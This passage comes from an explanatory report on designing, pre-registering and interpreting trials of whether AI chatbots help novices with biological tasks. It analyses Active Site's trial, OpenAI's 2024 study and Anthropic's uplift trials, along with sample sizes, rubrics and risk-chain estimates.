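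The team used an ordinal regression to model the furthest step each person reached, assuming that AI multiplies the odds of getting past every step by the same factor. This captures more than completion alone, because progress from the second step to the fourth counts even if the participant never finishes.

Recording how far participants get, rather than only whether they finish, can greatly reduce the number of people needed. Detecting an odds ratio of 2 takes about 450 people per arm when 6.6% of the control group finishes. With five levels of progress, about 110 per arm would be enough by a standard formula for ordered outcomes, assuming that participants end up spread evenly across the levels and that AI doubles the odds of getting past each one.

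In cloning, however, the AI arm lost its lead at the final step, which is the one that matters to somebody who needs the product. This pattern also conflicts with the assumption that AI helps equally at every step. A chatbot that helps with early steps but not the final one could produce a favorable odds ratio without enabling anyone to complete the task.

The early steps may also measure confidence more than skill. In every task, participants completed the first step by reporting that they had started. In three of the four tasks, they completed the second by requesting materials, whether or not the materials were correct. The AI arm sent its first cloning requests sooner, but this does not show that it asked for the right materials. Researchers should therefore choose the steps before the trial, preferably ones that require a correct result, and separately report the share of participants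 who finished.

### Why subgroups need so many people

A short calculation shows how many more people researchers need when they compare the gains of two groups. With N people split evenly between two arms and scores of variance σ², the estimated effect of AI has a variance of 4σ²/N, as in the comparison with crossover trials. Now suppose half the participants are novices and half are specialists. Each group's estimate uses only N/2 people, so its variance is 8σ²/N. The difference between the two effects combines the uncertainty of both:

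8σ²/N + 8σ²/N = 16σ²/N

In a trial split evenly between novices and specialists, the estimated difference between the two groups' gains from AI has four times the variance of the estimated average gain. If the difference is as large as the average, a trial needs four times as many people to detect it with the same power. For example, AI might add 15 points for novices and 5 for specialists, an average of 10 and a difference of 10. If the gains were 12.5 and 7.5, the difference would be half the average, and the trial would need sixteen times as many people, or 2,400 if 150 were enough to detect the average.

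*Principles and Guidelines* gives a figure of about four times as many participants, which researchers should treat as the favorable case. The multiple is higher when the groups are uneven, reaching about eleven if only 10% of participants are specialists.

Active Site's subgroup tests therefore had little power, and the team could run them only for cell culture because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. For a given increase in prior experience with language models, the odds ratio for AI's effect was multiplied by 0.57, with an interval from 0.28 to 1.16, so AI may have helped experienced users much less than beginners, or slightly more.

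Testing each arm separately doesn't solve the problem, because a relationship can be significant in one arm and not the other even when it is about as strong in both. In the internet arm, people with higher scores on a reasoning test were significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.95, P = 0.020). In the AI arm, the relationship was not significant (odds ratio 1.84, P = 0.075). The two odds ratios are nearly identical, and a direct test of the difference gave P = 0.90, so these results don't show that AI makes reasoning ability less important. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends the direct test for this reason.

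### Should uplift studies test hypotheses at all?

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded from their ten-person pilot at Los Alamos that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and that the outcome is too hard to measure. They also argue that regulators and developers don't currently face a go/no-go decision that depends on one unambiguous answer. They recommend that researchers record success at each stage, log mistakes and closely observe how people use the AI system. Unlike a single P value, these observations can show how AI helps or misleads people.

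One suggested rule of thumb bases sample size on the attacker's persistence. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the AI group should have at least about 100 people, so that the study can detect a success rate of about 1%. This is sensible, since a persistent attacker can benefit from help that rarely works. But with 100 people, the chance of seeing even one success at that rate is only 63%, and raising it to 95% takes about 300 people. One success would also not show uplift unless researchers knew how often people succeed without AI.

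*Principles and Guidelines* takes nearly the opposite position. It asks for P below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, before researchers make a novel causal claim about AI, because false findings in a young field can set bad precedents. It allows a looser threshold for direct replications and for very large pre-registered studies. With five people per arm, the Los Alamos pilot could not have met the 0.005 threshold in a two-sided test. Even if everyone with AI had finished and nobody without it had, P would have been about 0.008.

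*Principles and Guidelines* also rejects a simple division into significant and non-significant results, and it recommends recording chats and interviewing participants. The two sides' remaining disagreement is over whether a study must be large enough to support a causal claim. Descriptive studies help researchers find out why a chatbot fails and design a larger trial, but they can't put an upper limit on uplift.

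### When missing an effect costs more

The stricter threshold makes real effects easier to miss. If Active Site had used a two-sided test with P below 0.005, its planned 75 people per arm would have given it 57% power instead of 90%, even if its assumptions had been right. It would have needed about 141 people per arm to restore 90% power.

That may be a fair price for a reliable scientific literature, but it is a poor rule for deciding when to add safeguards. Suppose unnecessary safeguards cost F, mostly in blocked requests from honest scientists, and failing to add needed ones costs M. If q is the probability that uplift exceeds the acceptable margin, adding safeguards is cheaper on average when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × F, or

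q > F / (F + M)

If missing a dangerous uplift is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards whenever q is above 5%. This means it should leave them off only if it is at least 95% sure that the uplift is below the margin, which is essentially the reverse test again.

Strict standards of evidence are therefore more useful for claims of safety than for warnings. Almost any small trial will then lead to safeguards, even if the model is harmless. But a developer that wants to remove them will have a reason to pay for a larger trial, whereas it would have a reason to run a small one if null results were treated as reassuring. With a risk ratio of 2 as the margin, a developer following this rule would have kept its safeguards after Active Site's trial, even though slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it.

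## What does pre-registration prevent, and what can it not prevent?

Even a large trial can mislead if researchers choose how to analyse it after seeing the results. Pre-registration guards against this by having researchers deposit a dated record of their hypotheses, outcome measures and planned analysis, usually with a public registry, before they see any data. They can still depart from the plan, but readers can see that they did.

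### Ten outcomes and a false alarm

Suppose AI has no effect, and researchers test ten independent outcomes, each at the 5% level. The chance that none of the tests gives a false positive is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of the time at least one outcome looks significant. If the researchers report only a significant outcome, readers see a P value below 0.05 and don't know that the other tests showed no effect.

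Outcomes in real studies are usually correlated, because someone who does well on one task tends to do well on the next, and this lowers the 40%. But researchers make other choices that raise it again, such as whether to keep or drop people who missed sessions and whether to compare average scores or pass rates. Statisticians call this analytic flexibility. An honest researcher who tries one sensible analysis, finds the result odd and tries another has still tested twice. Checking the data early also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team tests its data after each fifth of the participants and stops at the first significant result, that chance is about 14% instead of 5%.

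One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten outcomes, each would have to reach 0.5%, and the chance of any false alarm falls back to just under 5%. But the stricter threshold also reduces power. A one-sided test with 80% power at the 5% level has only 46% power at 0.5%. Researchers avoid this loss if they name one primary outcome in advance, because then only one test counts as the main result. They can still report the other nine as exploratory.

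### Tuning a study towards "no uplift"

Pre-registration became common in fields where careers depend on finding effects. A developer that tests its own model for misuse has the opposite incentive, since a finding of no uplift lets it release the model with fewer restrictions. Choosing the headline outcome after seeing the results can also help a developer report no effect. Suppose AI improves five independent outcomes, and each test has 80% power. The chance that at least one test misses the improvement, giving the developer a null result to report, is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

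Researchers can also easily do this with the pass mark. Suppose AI raises everyone's score by half a standard deviation, and researchers report only how many people pass. The last column gives the number of people needed for 90% power in a one-sided 5% test.

| Pass mark | Pass without AI | Pass with AI | Difference | Risk ratio | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the control group's average | 50% | 69% | 19 points | 1.4 | 110 |
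| Two standard deviations higher | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 2.9 | 375 |

With 100 people per arm, a developer that chose the higher pass mark would more often than not find no significant difference. A critic could use the same mark to report the same modest improvement as AI nearly tripling the number of people who pass.

A developer can also choose a task so hard that nobody finishes it, hire strict graders, or test a weaker version of the model. Developers make these choices before collecting data, so pre-registration does not prevent them. It only records them so that outsiders can object.

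### What to fix in advance

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends registering the full protocol and statistical analysis plan, keeping every version public, and justifying each departure as it happens. For an uplift study, the plan should cover at least the following:

| Item | What researchers could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Task text | Add or remove a hint once early participants struggle |
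| Time limit | Stop the clock when the gap between arms suits them |
| Rubric and weights | Give more weight to whatever one arm did well |
| Pass mark | Move it until a difference appears or vanishes |
| Primary outcome | Promote whichever outcome gave the preferred answer |
| Exclusions | Call inconvenient participants inattentive and drop them |
| Statistical test | Run several and report one |
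| Model versions and safeguards | Leave out a version that helped too much or too little |
| Stopping rule | End the trial early, or extend it, because of the result so far |
| Decision rule | Decide afterwards that the uplift they found is harmless |

A threshold for concern is probably the easiest part of a pre-registration to omit, because researchers can complete a statistical analysis without it. But if a developer finds an uplift of 20 percentage points and did not set a threshold beforehand, it can claim afterwards that its threshold was 30. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard, requires a developer to say what evidence would have changed its conclusion about a model's risk. For full credit, the developer must also say whether it registered that interpretation, publicly or with a credible third party. In the standard's invented example, a developer sends its conditions to British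 and American government institutes before testing. Any three of the five conditions would raise the model's risk level, and one of them is a novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points.

If the wording is taken literally, a developer could earn full credit by admitting that it registered nothing, though the admission would still be useful to readers.

### Building and checking a rubric

Small changes to a rubric can reverse a result, so the rubric needs as much care as the statistical test. Suppose participants write instructions for mending a bicycle puncture, and graders score each answer for correct steps and for useful detail, such as how long to let the glue dry.

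| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 60% | 70% |
| Useful detail | 90% | 60% |
| Total, equal weights | 75% | 65% |
| Total, steps worth 80% | 66% | 68% |

If steps and details count equally, the AI arm scores higher than the control arm, but if steps are worth 80% of the total, it scores slightly lower. The two arms tie when steps are worth 75%. Equal weights and the 80% weighting are both defensible, since a cyclist needs the right steps most but will also fail without some of the details. Researchers therefore have to choose the weights before they know which arm wrote the longer answers.

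To build a rubric, researchers can ask specialists to write a model answer and list what a successful attempt must contain, then test the list on answers from a pilot. If nearly every pilot answer scores close to zero or full marks, the rubric can't distinguish between participants. If specialists rank the answers differently from the rubric, it is probably rewarding the wrong things, often length. OpenAI could not tell whether the GPT-4 users in its 2024 study gave more complete answers or just wrote more down.

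Graders should then score some of the same answers separately, without knowing the arm. Raw agreement can flatter them when success is rare. If two graders each pass a random 10% of answers, they will agree on 82% of them by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those graders agreed on 88% of answers, kappa would be (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18, or only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement.

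To measure how well graders agree on numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the graders. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests setting a minimum, such as 0.70, along with holding practice sessions and checking that graders don't become stricter or more lenient over time. At 0.70, a study with one grader per answer needs about 43% more participants than one with perfect grading. Averaging the scores of two independent graders reduces the increase to about 21%.

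OpenAI did much of this in its 2024 study. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote detailed rubrics from model performances of each task. A virologist with over ten years' experience in assessing dangerous research scored the answers blind. A second expert confirmed the scores, and a language model also checked them. But if the second expert saw the first one's marks, the confirmation is weak evidence that two people would have reached the same score independently.

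Graders will sometimes find a correct answer that the rubric does not cover. They should be able to add it while they are still blind to which study arm each answer came from, as long as they regrade every earlier answer under the new version. After unblinding, nobody should edit the rubric. If researchers find an error after that, they can publish the original and corrected results side by side.

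### Four changes to Active Site's plan

Active Site's laboratory trial is a good test of what registration achieves, because the team registered its plan and then had to change it. The team registered the trial on AsPredicted, an online registry, before participants began. It registered the full statistical analysis plan separately, after the trial had started but before the analysts knew which arm each participant was in. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives both registration numbers and describes four changes to the plan.

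| Change | When | Could it favour one arm? |
|---|---|---|
| An easier pipetting standard for moving on to later tasks | Day 2 | No, the same rule applied to both arms |
| A fivefold lower DNA yield for the cloning milestone | Before anyone submitted a sample | No, there were no results to look at |
| A fivefold lower output for success at virus production | After the trial, before unblinding | Not deliberately |
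| Fisher's exact test in place of a z-test | Before unblinding | Not deliberately, but it mattered near the 5% line |

The first change loosened the requirement for attempting the later tasks. Participants originally had to pipette with no more than 5% error before moving on. When few managed it, the team let anyone within 10% move on, and let the rest move on after ten days of trying. The standard for success at pipetting itself stayed at 5%. Under the original rule, any help AI gave with pipetting would also have given participants a head start on the later tasks. The new rule reduced that head start, so the trial measured something slightly different, but the rule was the same for both arms.

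The second change is the least troubling, because the team noticed in time that the supplied kits could not easily produce the amount of DNA the plan required.

The third change kept the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, although it looks the worst. After all the laboratory work was over, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production, which was part of the primary outcome. It said it had given participants too little material to reach the original mark, and it set the new one at the level its own staff could reach. The staff were still blind to the arms. If AI had no effect, each participant would have produced the same amount in either arm, and the arm labels would be random, so the 5% limit holds for any pass mark chosen without seeing the labels.

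Blinding gives weaker protection against a false null. A team that wanted to find no effect could look at the combined results of both arms, without knowing which arm anyone was in, and set the pass mark so high that almost nobody passed. Active Site lowered its mark, which could only add successes. But a change made before unblinding can still hide an effect, which matters for developers because they are more likely to be tempted towards a null result.

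The fourth change had a sound reason, because a z-test relies on an approximation that fails when successes are rare, as they were for the primary outcome. The choice of test did not change the conclusion for that outcome, since a z-test gives a P value of about 0.64 and Fisher's test gave 0.759, both far from significance.

The choice of test does matter for cell culture, where 53 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 without it. Fisher's test gave P = 0.059. A simple z-test on the same counts gives about 0.042, which would have counted as significant. With the adjustment for small samples that some statistical programs apply by default, the z-test also gives 0.059. "Z-test" can therefore refer to either of two procedures, only one of which gives a significant result here.

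Cell culture had 95 successes, so approximation was hardly a problem there, and the stated reason for changing the test was weaker than it was for the primary outcome. Using one test throughout was still the better policy, because choosing a test separately for each outcome would have created more flexibility. The team was blind when it made the switch, so it could not have known that this would turn a significant result into a non-significant one. The evidence that AI helped with cell culture is about equally strong with either test. A plan can avoid the problem by stating the exception in advance, for example that researchers will use Fisher's test if fewer than 20 people succeed.

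Registration also helps readers tell which of the trial's other analyses were planned. The one-sided tests were in the original registration, so the team did not adopt them later to make a P value look smaller. Most of the subgroup tests were in the analysis plan, but the tests of how heavily people used chatbots and YouTube were not. The team labels its pooled estimate of a 1.42-fold improvement as post hoc.

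### Did a correction hide an effect?

The report on OpenAI's 2024 study of biologists and students mentions no registered plan, and whether its results are statistically significant depends on which comparisons are made. The biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy than those without it. OpenAI compared the groups on every measure, for every task, and separately for biologists and students. After a Bonferroni correction for these comparisons, none of the differences was significant. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, which would have required no correction.

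Five measures, five tasks and two groups of people make 50 comparisons. If OpenAI corrected for all of them, each P value had to fall below 0.001 to be significant. A test that would have had 80% power on its own has about 27% power at that threshold. Each extra outcome makes the threshold stricter, so a developer that measures more outcomes and corrects for all of them is more likely to get a null result, even if most of the extra outcomes are unimportant.

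Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, argued that the correction was a mistake. He thought it belonged in studies that search many unrelated outcomes without a clear hypothesis, whereas this study had an obvious one, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had probably underreported the effect by accident, and he called for a larger study of experts with "a single preregistered test". Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes the same objection and says the results would have been significant without the correction. That claim is broader than OpenAI's footnote, which concerns only total accuracy.

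Marcus is right that total accuracy was the natural main outcome, but some of his other evidence is weaker. He points out that on each of the five tasks, more biologists with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 out of 10. This would happen by chance only once in 32 times if the tasks were independent coin tosses. But the same people did all five tasks, so a few able biologists in the GPT-4 group could have put it ahead on every one. He also notes that on one task 4 of 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached that score, against 1 of 25 without it. Fisher's exact test gives P = 0.17 for that difference, and Marcus picked the task after seeing the results for all of them, which is the kind of selection the Bonferroni correction is meant to discourage.

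Pre-registration would have settled the argument about the correction for multiple comparisons. If OpenAI had named the biologists' total accuracy as its primary outcome, one uncorrected test would have been enough, and it might have reported a significant uplift. If it had planned to treat a significant result in any of 50 comparisons as a warning, it would have needed some correction. The two analyses address different questions, and without a dated plan readers can't tell which question OpenAI asked first.

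Pre-registration would not have settled whether a gain of 0.88 points matters. OpenAI said that it did not know what size of gain would be dangerous, and that missing a real effect could do far more harm than a false alarm. It used 8 out of 10 as a level of concern and also reported other cut-offs, with similar results at 7. OpenAI did not hide its findings, which it described as a possible mild uplift, but a reader who saw only "not statistically significant" could easily have been reassured.

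### What a registered plan leaves open

A registered bad task is still a bad task. Registration doesn't enlarge a small sample either, or make an idle control group try harder.

Plans can also be vague. "We will compare performance between the groups" permits almost any analysis, and "we will exclude participants who do not engage" lets researchers decide later what engagement means. A simple check is to give the plan and some made-up data to two analysts who haven't spoken to each other. If they get different answers, the plan leaves a choice open.

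Pre-registration does not guarantee that results will be published. A developer could register five trials and publish only the two whose results it likes. Someone who checks a public registry may notice the missing three. Researchers can also depart from their plan without saying so, and readers who don't compare the plan with the paper will still give them credit for registering.

Pre-registration can pose a security risk particular to misuse studies. A detailed plan for a biological uplift study may contain the task and the marking scheme, and a good marking scheme for a dangerous task is close to a set of instructions. OpenAI withheld both for this reason. Publishing the tasks early would also let participants prepare for them, which would spoil the study.

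### Sealed plans and early review

Researchers can register an analysis plan without publishing it. The AEA RCT Registry, which the American Economic Association runs for social science trials, lets them keep the plan private until the work is done. In October 2025, one team's entry still listed its trial as in development, and the plan was hidden. By January 2026, the team had marked the trial as completed and made the plan public.

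A registry can also show that a plan was replaced. The change log of another trial on the AEA RCT Registry records that one plan file was replaced with another between July and September 2025. The log lists each file name with a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if even one character of the file changes. A developer could therefore publish the hash of a secret plan before a trial and release the plan years later, or show it privately to a regulator, who could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it.

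A hash alone doesn't prove that there was only one plan. A developer could prepare ten plans, publish each one's hash in a different place and later reveal whichever plan matched its results. That log also uses two old types of hash, MD5 and SHA-1. Specialists can now construct two different files with the same hash of either type, so a developer should use a newer type such as SHA-256.

Giving the plan to an outside body solves more of these problems. A government AI institute, for example, could confirm that it received only one plan on a given date, read the tasks and later compare the plan with the developer's report. Similarly, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers give any sensitive detail left out of the public report to an independent third party, and include a statement from that party in the report. Readers have to trust the third party, so it should not depend on the developer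 for money or continued access to models, and it should be free to say publicly that the developer broke its plan.

A registered report goes further than pre-registration alone because a journal sends the plan to reviewers before the researchers collect any data. Specialists can therefore object to a bad task while there is still time to change it. If the plan passes, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, including a null result. But peer review can take months, and a developer that waited for it might end up testing a model it had already replaced. Registered reports are a better fit for large independent trials like Active Site's. For tests before a release, a standing panel with security clearance could review a reusable plan once, and then only the changes for each new model.

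### Standards for reporting

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 scored criteria designed for benchmarks. For uplift studies it offers only provisional advice, drawn from interviews with people who have run them. It recommends that researchers disclose how they chose the task and measures, whether they consulted specialists in the field, how they defined a "novice", and what a small sample can't show. They should also report the steps they took to prevent rule-breaking, any training in AI, and whether safeguards were on. For registration and analysis plans, it mostly refers researchers to existing tools from medicine and the social sciences, such as CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials.

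This is a sensible list, but the advice on uplift studies has no scoring system, and a developer could follow all of it when reporting a badly designed trial. *STREAM* describes itself as a standard for the quality of reporting, not of the tests themselves.

*Principles and Guidelines* proposes four levels of transparency and argues that researchers should make stronger causal claims only when outsiders can check more of the work.

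| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | Researchers say whether they registered a plan, shared data and so on, and how |
| 2. Sharing | They deposit the plan, data, code and materials where others can use them |
| 3. Verification | An independent party confirms that these are complete, that the code gives the published results and that the plan predates the data |
| 4. Repeatability | Others rerun the analysis, try different reasonable analyses, and repeat the study with new participants |

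Active Site's trial clearly goes beyond the first level, because both plans and the analysis code are public. The fourth level is demanding for good reason. In social and behavioural science research cited by the guidelines, 74% of reanalyses of the same data reached the original conclusion, but only 34% came close to the original numbers. When researchers repeated studies with new participants, the effects were typically less than half as large, and registration can't guarantee that an effect will replicate.

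The ladder suits misuse studies less well than other studies. Each of the first three levels builds on the one below, so a study whose tasks are too dangerous to share cannot rise above the first, even if a government institute has read every document and rerun the code. For such studies, private verification should count for more than public sharing. The guidelines also acknowledge that they are untested, and nobody has yet shown that following them produces better trials.

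### Do developers register their trials?

Uplift trials have no central register, so there is no reliable count of how many developers have registered theirs. OpenAI's 2024 report describes its recruitment, grading and statistical tests at length but doesn't mention registration. A developer may have filed a sealed plan without saying so, but readers who don't know about the plan can't treat it as a reason to trust the results.

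Researchers studying a harmless subject can't cite secrecy as a reason not to pre-register. Those studying the use of Google's Gemini in science lessons at a network of schools in Lucknow, India, registered their trial plan publicly. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* sets out how they will assign whole classes to the programme and analyse tests taken before and after a term. Researchers running a misuse study could publish nearly everything in such a plan, including the sample size, primary outcome, exclusions and statistical test, and seal only the tasks and the rubric. Until developers do this, readers should treat an unregistered finding of "no significant uplift" as exploratory, just as they would an unregistered alarming one.

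## How does a measured difference become an estimate of risk?

Suppose a developer runs a well-designed, registered trial and finds that AI raises novices' success rate at a laboratory task by 10 percentage points. Whether that is dangerous depends on things the trial did not measure: how many people would attempt something harmful, how many of them could use the model, what they would still have to do after the tested task, and how much harm a success would cause.

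Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a paper on making AI companies' safety rules comparable, write the expected harm from one type of attack as

attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The risk that AI adds is this product with AI minus the same product without it. A trial helps estimate only the middle term, and usually only part of it.

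| Link in the chain | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| People with a given level of skill | Counts of graduates and workers |
| Share who would try | Judgement, with some help from past cases |
| Share who can get the AI system's help | Tests of safeguards, and judgement |
| Success at the tested steps | Uplift trial |
| Success at all other steps | Judgement |
| Harm per success | Past events, and judgement |

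*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that uplift studies are most common for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because reliable risk estimates for such rare disasters don't exist.

### Counting the added successes

Since novices and specialists differ in number, motive and skill, researchers have to calculate each group separately and add the results:

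added successes = sum over groups of (people × attempt rate × change in success probability)

As an invented example, suppose there are a million novices and 10,000 specialists, and that one in 1,000 novices and one in 200 specialists make an attempt.

| Group | Attempts | Success without AI | Success with AI | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 3 |
| Specialists | 50 | 10% | 15% | 2.5 |

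AI quadruples the novices' success rate and raises the specialists' by only half, but it adds nearly the same number of successes in each group. If a specialist's success did twice as much harm as a novice's, specialists would account for most of the added harm.

A trial's overall average can give a badly misleading estimate of risk. In a trial with equal numbers of novices and specialists, the average gain would be 2.65 percentage points. Applying this average to all 1,050 attempts gives about 28 added successes, five times the correct total of 5.5, because specialists make up half of the trial but less than 5% of the attempts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for each group for a similar reason. It argues that states and similarly well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms, but that even a modest improvement could matter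 more when combined with their specialist staff and advanced laboratories.

The table assumes that everyone who tries gets the AI system's help. If safeguards kept 80% of the novices from getting that help, AI would add 0.6 novice successes instead of 3. Anterola and colleagues account for access with a multiplier, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's service. It is lower for restricted access and can exceed 1 for an open-weight model.

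The table also assumes that AI doesn't change how many people try. If easier access to expertise prompted another 1,000 novices to make an attempt, AI would add 7 novice successes, raising the total from 1 to 8. No uplift trial can detect a change in the number of attempts, because researchers assign the task to every participant.

Researchers could not measure the novices' success rates directly either. The sample-size formula used earlier gives about 4,700 people per arm for 90% power to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.4%, and each participant would have to attempt the entire project. Researchers therefore test single steps and use the results to infer the success rate for the whole project.

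### How many people would try?

The attempt rate is probably the least certain number in the risk estimate. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet its deadliest modern biological attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Most people with the skill to carry out such an attack have no wish to do so, and would-be attackers seldom have the training they would need.

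This history is reassuring about specialists but less so about novices. Some people may never have attempted a biological attack because they knew they would fail, and AI could change that. An attempt rate estimated from the past would then be too low for the group that AI helps most.

Developers' own records may provide some evidence. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the company's report before its release and called its findings "chilling". But a company sees only its own users, and it may mistake a curious student for an attacker or miss one who hides his purpose.

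Without good data, analysts use expert judgement. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which covers how smaller wars could affect the danger from AI, rates three parts of the risk of catastrophic terrorism separately. If conflict helps AI capabilities spread, the paper rates a rise in the attempt rate as unlikely, a rise in the success rate as highly likely, and a rise in severity as a realistic possibility. Separating the three makes it easier to see where experts disagree. But the ratings give the probability of an increase, not its size, so they can't replace the numbers in the formula.

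### What happens across several steps

Suppose AI raises the success rate at each of a project's four steps from 50% to 70%, a factor of 1.4. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four rises from 6.25% to 24%, a factor of 1.4⁴ ≈ 3.8.

The steps may not be independent, however. Suppose that half of the people can do all four steps and the other half can do none. Each step still has a 50% success rate, but so does the whole project. If AI raises the capable share to 70%, the success rate becomes 1.4 times as high for both the individual steps and the project. Four separate trials, each with different participants, would produce the same results whether or not the steps were independent. To tell the difference, researchers need to follow the same people from one step to the next.

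An untested step can change the answer even more:

| Chance of passing the untested fifth step | Whole project without AI | Whole project with AI | Risk ratio | Added successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.25% | 24% | 3.8 | 178 |
| 1% | 0.0625% | 0.24% | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | Undefined | 0 |

If AI doesn't help with the fifth step but some people can still pass it, the risk ratio from the tested steps remains correct for the whole project. However, the number of added successes, which is what matters for risk, falls a hundredfold, or to zero if nobody can pass. This reduction lasts only while the fifth step stays hard, because anyone who found a way past it would get the full benefit of AI on the other four.

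Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. They find that most evaluations concentrate on the first stage and part of the third, and that there is no agreed way to test AI's contribution to the fourth and fifth, which have the greatest potential consequences. Failure at a late stage can greatly reduce the harm. The Aum Shinrikyo cult made the nerve agent sarin but, according to Transformer, never worked out how to release it effectively. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people when it could have killed hundreds.

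The number of steps also affects who is most likely to succeed. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a world with many weak actors and very few powerful ones. When many steps are necessary, the most likely perpetrator is highly capable, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, however, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators. An AI system that did a whole step for its user would therefore shift the risk towards novices more than one that only gave better advice.

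Anterola and colleagues tried to quantify the entire chain for cyberattacks. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year (with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion) and calculated that AI adds about $68 billion. Roughly 73% of that increase comes from routine crime such as phishing. The calculation assumes that AI doesn't benefit defenders. If defenders could prevent three quarters of the added routine crime, the increase would fall to about $31 billion. The researchers describe their inputs as illustrative, and many are their own assumptions. For biology, they considered the evidence too limited to support any number.

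### Anthropic's laboratory pilot

Anthropic has published more than most developers about how it used uplift trials in a release decision. It started in 2024 with a trial in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and the internet and the others with only the internet. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that there was no evidence of uplift and that everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude.

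Anthropic took the pilot's result as a hint that tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than many had suggested, but acknowledged that the pilot was very small and the procedures fairly basic. Because of the ceiling effect, the result gives almost no information about uplift. Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, presumably Active Site's trial. The low success rates in Active Site's trial suggest that people did well in the pilot because its tasks were easy.

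### Two days to write a plan

In Anthropic's other trials, participants had up to two days to draft a written plan for acquiring a biological weapon, either with basic internet resources alone or with Claude as well. Anthropic removed the model's safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic ran two trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one with its own employees and one with people recruited through the company Sepal. Participants in both had 12 hours over the two days. The Claude 4 trial used participants from Sepal and Mercor, in groups of 8 to 10.

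| Model and participants | Internet only | With Claude | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sepal | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic staff | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* says the company had pre-registered an average score of 80% with the model as a threshold for indicating dangerous capability. Anthropic's analysis of possible attacks also suggested that a fivefold uplift in a realistic trial would add significant risk, and that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. Anthropic applied similar limits to the written trials to be cautious, although it considers such trials much weaker evidence about real attacks.

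Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below both limits. One employee scored 91% with the model's help, but even the best plan contained critical mistakes. Anthropic kept the model at ASL-2, its ordinary level of safeguards, and warned that its next model might well need stronger ones.

The limits are hard to interpret. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that five times a control score of 25% is 125%. If scores cannot exceed 100%, no model could reach the fivefold limit. The lower limit, 2.8 times the control score, is attainable at 70%, which is 7 percentage points above the Opus 4 group's average.

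The estimate also depends on the grading rubric. When Deloitte updated the rubric, the estimated uplift for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 to 1.53. That change is more than twice the gap between Opus 4's result and the 2.8 limit, so a different but equally reasonable rubric might have put Opus 4 on the other side of that limit.

A rubric score is not a probability of success. Suppose a plan has ten steps worth equal marks, every step must be right, and mistakes are independent. With an average score of 25%, about one plan in a million would be entirely right. With 63%, it would be about one in 100, and with 80%, about one in nine. The 2.5-fold rise from 25% to 63% would therefore make a fully correct plan about 10,000 times more likely, but 99 plans in 100 would still fail. Real mistakes are not independent, and a determined person could correct some of them later. In the Claude 4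 trial, every participant made critical mistakes, so no plan in either arm was workable.

Anthropic says in the Claude 4 system card that it isn't sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates rely on a "probabilistic model". The card doesn't include the model, so outsiders can't check how Anthropic arrived at the figure of 2.8.

### The decision to apply ASL-3

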